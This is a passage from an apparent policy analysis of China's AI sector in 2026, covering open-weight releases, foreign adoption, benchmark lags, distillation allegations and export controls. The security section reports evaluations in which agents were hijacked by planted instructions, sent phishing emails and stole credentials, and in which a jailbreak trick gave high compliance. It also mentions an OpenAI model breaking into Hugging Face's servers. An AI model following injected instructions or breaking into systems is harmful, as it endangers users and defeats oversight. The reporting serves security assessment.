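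The state's investments do not fit the wide-use view neatly either. At least 44% of the AI fund's traceable money went to two model developers, DeepSeek and Kling, and the fund also led Moonshot's round. Officials reportedly wanted the few H200 chips they let in to be used for training. A government that cared only about wide use would have had little reason to reserve its best chips for making new models.

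Still, this is far from a state programme to build AGI. Such a programme would presumably concentrate chips and money on one or two developers, while China's local governments spread theirs over many similar funds and data centres. The AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI, but this is weaker evidence that the government isn't pursuing it than it looks, because the State Council can tell ministries and state companies to adopt AI but cannot order a breakthrough. The government seems to be planning for wide use of AI, leaving the competition to build the most capable model mainly to private companies, and buying small stakes in the ones that are doing well.

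## Chinese open-weight models abroad

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China (2026). By the end of the month anyone could download all 2.8 trillion of its parameters. China's export controls have so far barely restricted releases like this one, which give foreigners access to far more Chinese AI than the sale of Manus would have.

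### Why developers publish weights

Developers can attract customers by publishing models that those customers can test themselves. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, has little reason to trust a Beijing start-up's own test scores, but it can download the model and test it. DeepSeek made its name abroad this way with R1 in January 2025, and The Straits Times dates the worldwide spread of Chinese models from that release.

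Outside developers also adapt the models to new languages and compress them to run on ordinary computers, all for free. The leading model families seldom come with official versions in GGUF, a file format for running models locally, so volunteers make them. People download GGUF versions of Alibaba's Qwen models about 39.6 million times a month, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of a report by Hugging Face. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Alibaba has pursued this cycle deliberately. It publishes Qwen in many sizes so that developers keep reusing it as a component, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

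Publishing model weights also lets Chinese developers reach customers who distrust Chinese services. A hospital that will not send patients' records to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own servers.

Foreign users who run a model themselves supply their own chips. Moonshot would otherwise have to find chips for every foreign customer while also training its next model. A developer that could not have served those customers anyway gives up less by publishing its model's weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) interprets China's support for open weights as a response to the country's chip shortage. Leading Chinese founders think the shortage puts China about two years behind the United States in compute.

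Of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026, 81% came under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which both allow free commercial use, compared with 29% of American models of that size. Developers therefore have to make money in other ways, mainly by selling API access and cloud services. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper from an Indian think tank, lists the promotion of Chinese cloud services among China's reasons, along with prestige and a wish to undermine the revenue of American laboratories. The effect on American revenue is easier to show than the intention behind it. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5, but Z.ai would want to keep its prices low even if it had no wish to harm Anthropic.

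### Did the state lead or follow?

In DeepSeek's case, state support mostly came after the company released R1. The release preceded the AI Plus plan's endorsement of open-source technology by seven months and the national AI fund's purchase of a small stake in DeepSeek by about seventeen months. Xi Jinping's call to "encourage open-source" came the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gives the state more credit. It judges that government support played a substantial role, though not the only one, in the success of Chinese open-weight models, and warns that the support may not last. Both accounts can be right if the support consisted largely of letting developers publish and later praising them for it. Webster points out that observers have predicted a crackdown since R1, but Chinese developers have kept releasing open-weight models.

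Alibaba kept its best models closed for a year and a half, and officials continued to consult it about AI policy. This is good evidence that officials did not require openness.

### Alibaba closes its best models, then publishes one

Alibaba launched its Max line of large models in January 2025 and offered them only through its API and chat app, while publishing the weights of smaller models. It later kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed too and began charging for its coding tool, which *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* took as a sign that Alibaba now cared more about revenue than reach. According to Digital Today, Alibaba's cloud division said it closed the 3.5 version of the Omni series because developers had not downloaded the open version much.

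ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* said the companies were closing their models because they needed money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. It argued that small open models might help a Chinese company enter foreign markets but would not earn enough to pay for a one-gigawatt data centre.

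In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its best model. While Alibaba had kept the weights of its top models private, Moonshot and Z.ai had taken turns leading among open models, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts. Chinese developers had also raised more money by then, as DeepSeek's funding rounds show. In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world, according to 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

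The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicted a mix of open and closed models, which is roughly what has happened. Baidu, for example, still keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed. Alibaba changed its mind about open release twice in two years, apparently for commercial reasons, so it could do so again without an order from Beijing.

### How much do foreigners use them?

Nobody counts the foreign users of Chinese models. The available figures are counts of files, published models or text, mostly on Hugging Face and on OpenRouter, an American platform that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account.

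| Measure | 2026 figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 1.15 billion for Chinese models by March, 723 million for American ones | The number of people behind each download |
| Models built on other models | 70% of new ones in February had a Chinese base | Private versions that companies never publish |
| API traffic | About half of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of October | Direct sales by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
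| Models from one country | 49.3% of new South Korean models from January to August had a Chinese base | Whether anyone uses them |

The first two rows come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or about 82%.

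These figures count every request for a model's files as a download. If a software company's automated tests fetch a small Qwen model 50 times a day, they add 18,250 downloads a year, even if no one uses the model. A bank that downloads Kimi K3 once and offers it to 20,000 employees adds one download. Small models therefore dominate the count. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

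The totals also depend heavily on who is counting. Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, more than twice what Lambert and Brand counted over more than two years. Lambert and Brand excluded several kinds of model and removed suspicious spikes from the older data. Alibaba's figure is more than 3 billion, which Fortune (2026) reports as six months of downloads and eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports as a running total across several platforms. China's industry ministry claims 10 billion for all Chinese open models. Qwen's lead over Google and Meta is so wide that the ranking is probably right, but the totals are a very poor measure of how many people use it.

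Models built on other models are better evidence, because someone has chosen a base model and done some work on it. Hugging Face hosts more than 170,000 models built on Qwen, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Many are students' experiments or simple format conversions, and some come from developers in China.

The South Korean figures don't have that last problem. In *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, Ma (2026) reports on a think tank's study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Nearly half had a Chinese base, up from 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. Over the same period, the American share fell from 79.5% to 35.9%. Only 14.9% of the 2026 models had a South Korean base. American companies build on Chinese models too. 腾讯科技 reports that most of the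 American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released from January to July were adaptations of Chinese ones, many of them made by Nvidia and AMD to suit their own chips.

Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens on OpenRouter between 5 and 11 October, and American models processed 18.97 trillion, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). The other 66 trillion are unaccounted for, perhaps because the breakdown by country covers only the most popular models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed 41 trillion. DeepSeek has far fewer downloads than Qwen, so a ranking by downloads would badly understate its importance.

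OpenRouter is a small part of the market and attracts developers who shop around for low prices. By mid-November Chinese models were processing 119 trillion tokens a week there, less than a quarter of what China uses in a day. Token counts are also a poor measure of value. Many companies now use "model routing", in which software sends simple tasks to a cheap model and complex reasoning or important code to an expensive one. If a firm has a Chinese model sort 10,000 emails and Claude redesign its payment system, the Chinese model may process most of the tokens while Anthropic gets most of the money.

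### Companies, governments and poorer countries

Company adoption is harder to measure because firms seldom announce which model they run. On Vercel, an American platform for building websites and apps, open models from all countries combined handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Cost is an obvious attraction, since analysts at the bank UBS found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way.

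Singapore's national AI programme built the fourth version of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba had already trained Qwen on 119 languages, which saved Singapore most of the cost of training a model from scratch.

The use of Chinese models in poorer countries is much debated, but there is little data on it. Microsoft estimated in early 2026 that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Such figures mainly reflect the use of chatbots that run on the developer's computers, not downloaded models.

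Hardware limits what a poorer country can do with free weights. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need ten chips. In practice, a buyer would need two eight-chip servers, which would have cost about $580,000 at Chinese prices in late 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would take up only 13.5 gigabytes at the same compression and can run on a good home computer. A university in Malawi could easily run the Qwen model but would probably have to rent access to Kimi K3 from a cloud company.

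Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build Ethiopia's telephone network. Ethiopia got the network quickly, but needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is a useful warning about cloud contracts and data centres but fits the weights themselves less well. Replacing a country's phone masts is slow and expensive, while a ministry can download a rival model in an afternoon, though it must then adapt and test the model.

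### What China can take back

An insurer in Brazil might use two Chinese models. It could train Kimi K3 further on its own records and run it on its own servers to assess claims, while its customer chat sends each question to DeepSeek's API.

| Event | Claims model on its own servers | Customer chat through the API |
|---|---|---|
| The developers delete their published weights | Keeps working | Keeps working |
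| DeepSeek cuts off foreign users | Keeps working | Stops at once |
| China withholds all future versions | Keeps working but falls behind | Keeps working, on an ageing model |
| Brazil bans Chinese models | Has to stop | Has to stop |

If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, the insurer would lose only the ability to download it again from there. It should keep a backup, though other people's copies would probably remain online. The licence can also matter, because Apache 2.0 is expressly irrevocable while a developer's custom terms might not be.

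If DeepSeek cut off its API, customers would notice within minutes. But because DeepSeek has published V4.1 Flash, the insurer could rent the same model from a cloud company outside China, perhaps within days. It would have to change some software, check that the answers were still good and perhaps pay more. If the chat had used ERNIE 5.0, the insurer could not rent the same model elsewhere. It would have to choose a different model, rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests, which could take weeks or months.

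Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that if future models were withheld, existing products would keep working but fall behind. Moonshot went from K3 to K3.1 Pro in about four months, so after a year without new releases, an insurer using K3 to process claims might be two or three versions behind. It would also get no fixes from Moonshot if someone found a new way to trick K3 into approving false claims. Competitors using newer models could gradually process claims more cheaply.

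Foreign AI developers might lose more than the insurer would. Sequoia notes that Western start-ups use each new Chinese model as a base for their own models, as a teacher for distillation and as a source of training data. Sequoia invests in American AI companies, so it has a stake in the policies it recommends, but the South Korean figures support its point about dependence on Chinese models.

Future versions are also the easiest part for Beijing to control, because the draft export catalogue would require a licence before a first release. But the threat of withholding them has weakened, because Western developers are publishing more. Thinking Machines, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and Reflection all released notable open models in the autumn of 2026. The insurer could switch to one of these, but it would have to pay to repeat its own training and accept any loss in quality compared with the best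 Chinese model.

Although Beijing cannot switch off the claims model, the insurer's own government can make it illegal to use (last row of the table).

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot released K3, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

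Three months later, when MOFCOM published the draft export catalogue, its spokesperson made members a more specific promise, that China would give "more convenience and support" to technology exports between them. The promise covers exports needed to build up members' abilities, share technology or develop common rules. A training centre for Laotian engineers would presumably qualify, but a private model for an Indonesian bank might not.

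Members cannot have gained much from this promise so far. The licence requirement it would spare them does not apply until the revised catalogue is in force, and interim registration makes no exception for them. Xinhua's report of the signing mentions no fund, chips or models for members. Nor do they get special access to published weights, since a company in Germany can download K3 on the same terms as one in Laos.

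Membership could become valuable for obtaining things that nobody can download, such as a closed model installed in a ministry's own data centre, the software for a large computing cluster, or Chinese engineers to run it. Russia might gain the most, because American rules bar it from buying advanced accelerators. Once the catalogue is final, the simplest test of membership's value will be whether MOFCOM approves the same kind of contract faster for Pakistan than for a country that did not sign.

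### Censorship, security and bans

Chinese developers have to train the models they offer at home to pass the CAC's content tests, so some of the censorship remains in the weights that people abroad download. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test, which matters because an American agency is not a neutral judge of Chinese AI.

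Users can also change the weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Such retraining works best for biases that somebody has thought to look for. The remaining biases are a much greater concern for a school that uses a model to teach history than for an insurer that uses one to sort water damage claims.

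Security problems affect more users. In the same American evaluation, AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details in the simulations. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

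In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable weights itself, so local deployment would not have solved the problem. It thought the increase might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had caused it deliberately.

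Both sets of tests are about a year old, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models. The results are a good reason to test the new models but do not show that they have the same flaws. Sequoia points out that weights do not reveal what data a developer used or whether someone poisoned it, so testing could miss a hidden trigger. Customers of closed American models cannot inspect the training data either, though they may have more confidence in the company or in the courts that can punish it.

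Running a model locally removes one serious risk, because customers' data need not go to China. Many early government restrictions were about this risk. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over its handling of personal data. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government use within days, and South Korea stopped new downloads of the app for about two months. A rule against an app may not cover a copy of the weights on a ministry's own servers. A government that also wants to ban the weights will have trouble finding them, because a developer can rename a model built on Qwen and not disclose its origin.

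The Straits Times reports that some American experts now want the United States to regulate the use of Chinese models. A broad ban would also affect the many American open models built from Chinese ones, and would deprive cybersecurity defenders of a useful tool. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company used a Chinese model to investigate after an OpenAI model broke into its servers. A narrower rule could keep Chinese models out of systems where a hidden flaw would be most dangerous, such as power grids and military networks, and require anyone who gives a model access to passwords or payments to first test whether it can be hijacked. American models should have to pass the same test.

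## How far Chinese models trail the best American ones

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best American models on sale to the public. Other estimates from 2026 range from two months to ten, mostly because researchers chose different tests, models and dates. Many of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

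### Turning a score into months

To express the gap in months, a researcher takes a Chinese model's score, finds the first American model that scored at least as high, and counts the days since its release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on that index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the answer depends on the day chosen for Kimi:

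| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot began offering K3.1 Pro through its API | 52 |
| 4 November | Moonshot published the weights | 64 |
| 3 December | Raschka made the comparison | 93 |

The 52-day figure is the best measure of how closely Moonshot follows its American rivals. A company can use the 93-day figure to see how dated the best downloadable model is now.

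The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. If no other open model overtook it, the lag had grown to more than six months by 3 November. K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 days the next day. Two accurate estimates made a week apart could therefore have differed by a factor of three.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the leading model is. At launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other ranking, the Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes (*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

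Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5 had reached that score 177 days before Raschka's comparison. Among models that anyone can download, China therefore leads the United States by about three months.

### The choice of tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The results DeepSeek had published made the model look about as good as American models released two months earlier.

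CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

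The gap varied enormously between tests:

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
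| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

Part of the explanation is that public questions and answers spread online and end up in training data, even if no developer intends it. But DeepSeek's model also did badly on the public hacking challenges. The mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses different benchmarks for different periods.

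*How far behind are open models?*, an essay on LessWrong, found the same split across 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Developers can also tune the way a test is run. When CAISI evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for mathematics, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. Developers choose which results to publish, too. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

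CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind. Estimates of DeepSeek's lag differ almost fourfold depending on the tests used.

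CAISI is part of the US government, which is trying to hold China back, so its choice of tests deserves suspicion. However, it fixed its list of tests before seeing DeepSeek's results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Outsiders cannot repeat PortBench because CAISI keeps the tasks secret. No Chinese state body seems to publish a comparable estimate, so the Chinese side of the argument comes mostly from the developers.

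### Hacking ability and restricted models

Chinese models have generally been further behind at hacking than on general indexes. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) combined cyber tests into one index and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag depends on how long the task is. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks but almost seven months behind on an attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

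Kimi K3 reached step 17 of that attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, in a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The leading American models turned about 20 of them into exploits that could run any code the attacker wanted, while K3 did so with none.

Moonshot's models have since improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro came out. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months predates K3.1 Pro and may already be too high, at least for attacks of this kind.

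Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and Raschka's method would leave it out. Counting such restricted models dates an ability from when it first existed, rather than from when an ordinary customer could first buy it. Neither approach counts models used only inside a laboratory. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before that model's release, K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December would rise from three months to five. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, but outsiders cannot compare them with the American ones.

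| Estimate | Chinese or open model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 months (2 when the weights came out) |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4½ months, from the release dates |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains, partly private tests | 6 months (4 on cyber) |
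| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains, partly private tests | 8 months |

A lag of three to six months is a reasonable summary for general-purpose models. It is closer to three months on popular public tests and closer to six on unfamiliar problems. No CAISI evaluation cited here covers the best Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, on PortBench or CAISI's other private tasks, so its lag on those is still uncertain.

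### The trend since DeepSeek R1

Three Chinese models trailed closed models by successively shorter times at release, but averages over many models show no such trend. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, 130 days after a closed model had first reached its score, according to Raschka. Kimi K3's lag at release was 95 days and K3.1 Pro's was 64. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were three months behind on average, and in May 2026 it put the average since January at four months.

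The apparent trend depends heavily on the starting point. DeepSeek's V3, released a month before R1, was almost ten months behind by yaroslavvb's count, the widest gap on that chart, so a trend that starts there shows Chinese developers catching up quickly. The LessWrong essay found the smallest gap around R1, which gives the impression that they have since fallen further behind.

AISI measured a gap in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same since. Overall, Chinese developers seem to have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier since R1 without clearly narrowing the gap.

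Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate, putting open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It uses data from the research group METR on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people 12 hours, the best open model succeeds at half of those that take about seven hours.

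Mozilla also finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection relies on a short series of releases, and Mozilla has an interest in the result because it campaigns for open-source software. Open models' progress may also slow, since developers who copy known methods can progress faster than the leader only until they run out of methods to copy.

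### Methods, published research and talent

Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own design. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) lists the main ideas, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), a way for the model to relate distant parts of a text with less computation, and a "mixture of experts", which uses only a small part of the model for each token. Each can help a developer get more from the same chips. Because Moonshot publishes its weights, outsiders can check that the model has the design it describes, but measuring how much each idea contributed would take expensive training runs.

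Published research helps Chinese laboratories learn from one another. When DeepSeek or Moonshot describes a method that works, Z.ai can adopt it without repeating the failed experiments. American companies reveal less about their methods, but rivals can learn even from a product launch that a goal is achievable. Learning from others in this way explains a short lag well, but it would not help a Chinese laboratory that had taken the lead.

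Talent is harder to assess because the engineers' results are the main evidence of their skill, so explaining the results by that skill is somewhat circular. Still, a laboratory with few chips must have capable engineers to come this close to the best American models, and Beijing's reported travel limits suggest that officials regard such engineers as scarce.

### The distillation allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it also accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. Three American security agencies issued their joint warning in September, and OpenAI published its first report on its measures against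 distillation around the same time.

Though large for a customer, these numbers are small for a training run. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token training set. Claude's answers could not have replaced ordinary training, but they could still have been valuable at the end of it, when developers use much smaller sets of well-solved problems to teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. By the same calculation, DeepSeek collected only 300 million tokens, so distilling Claude is a less convincing explanation for its models than for MiniMax's.

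Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from its original architecture and that K3 was not distilled from an existing model. This only partly answers the charge, because an original architecture can help a model learn more efficiently, but the model can still be trained on another model's outputs. The published weights do not show whether this happened because they do not include the training data.

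After K3, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months Chinese developers released only their smaller, faster models. Critics concluded that Chinese progress had depended on it. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro with a shorter lag than K3, which 佘 calls a direct counterexample. It is good evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, though Moonshot could have gathered answers from American models before the defences improved. Several more generations of competitive models would be much more convincing.

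The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on exploits. That would be plausible if American models refused to show users how to write exploits, since a student model cannot learn from answers that are missing from its training data. But K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, even though few outsiders had the access to Mythos 5 that distilling it would require. Distillation probably saved some Chinese developers time and money, but it is unlikely to be the main reason their models are so close to the best American ones.

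### Why a large compute gap produces a small score gap

Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, yet the best Chinese model is only months behind the best American one. One reason is that tests measure a single copy of a model, which takes few chips to run. Moonshot's K3 scored no lower because the company had too little computing capacity to meet demand, though the shortage led Moonshot to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

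A laboratory can also concentrate its chips on its best model. Suppose an American company has ten times as many accelerators as a Chinese one:

| Use | American company | Chinese company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 600,000 | 20,000 | 30 to 1 |
| Experiments | 300,000 | 20,000 | 15 to 1 |
| Training the next flagship model | 100,000 | 60,000 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 to 1 |

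The two flagship models could get similar scores, because extra compute brings diminishing returns and better methods can easily offset a 1.7-fold difference in compute. Publishing the weights makes this allocation easier to sustain, since other companies then supply the chips to serve many of the users.

The amount of hardware needed for a given score also falls quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card perform as well as the best models did a year or less earlier. This helps whoever comes second, but not enough in three months to make up for a tenfold difference in training compute.

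The Chinese company in the example runs fewer experiments so that it can train a strong flagship, which could leave it with fewer new ideas for the next one. Its small customer base may also become a handicap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed laboratories to pull ahead by training models continually on user feedback, and expects the long-term contest to depend more on economics than on ability. If that is right, the American company's thirtyfold lead in serving customers would eventually show up in the scores as well.

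## The arguments over whether the controls shift the balance

The Chinese government says its draft export catalogue is routine and not aimed at any country. Outside the government, some people think China's controls change little because compute determines who leads in AI. Others think the controls protect Chinese strengths, hurt Chinese developers, harm third countries most, or mainly give Beijing something to bargain with.

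### MOFCOM's account

In answers published by 凤凰网, MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministry had revised the catalogue many times since 2001, adding some technologies and removing others. The spokesperson said the latest revision "does not target any specific country, region or entity" (as translated in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026), and that every major economy controls exports in these fields to some degree.

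The catalogue's history partly supports this, and 17 of the 40 new entries cover solar power and biomedicine. But a routine procedure can still be used in a particular dispute, as in 2020, when a revision gave MOFCOM a say over the sale of TikTok. The claim that China treats all countries alike is also doubtful, because the spokesperson promised easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

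### Compute decides who leads

Anthropic and many other American supporters of chip controls think the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, explains their reasoning. AI companies already use AI to help build their next models, which is called recursive self-improvement. If models could eventually build their successors without human help, whoever had the compute to run the most copies might pull far ahead.

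Anthropic's argument is about American controls, but it implies that most Chinese ones matter little. Stopping the sale of Manus did not move any accelerators, and neither does requiring a licence to export a model. Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies can use, including compute they rent:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
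|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly control rentals, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The worst result for China is a 17-fold gap. Either a softer American policy or fast growth in Chinese chip production would cut it to 5-fold, and both together would cut it to 3-fold. On this view, China's most important control is its limit on importing H200s, which works against China until Huawei can make many more chips.

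All this assumes that a country with much more compute will end up with much better models. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that three years of increasingly strict American chip controls opened no lasting gap, and that the gap narrowed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad throughout those years. The American rule of November 2026 against such rentals will be a better test. CNBC reported that tighter access to chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap through 2027 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell whether the chip restrictions or the limits on distillation were responsible.

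Compute may also matter less in industry. Luong argues that factories using AI produce data that can improve it, and that American chip controls "are not well suited to addressing the physical loop", as quoted in *China’s use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026). A Chinese company with cameras on a thousand assembly lines might build a better model for spotting faulty parts than an American company with ten times its compute.

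### Keeping companies, people and methods at home

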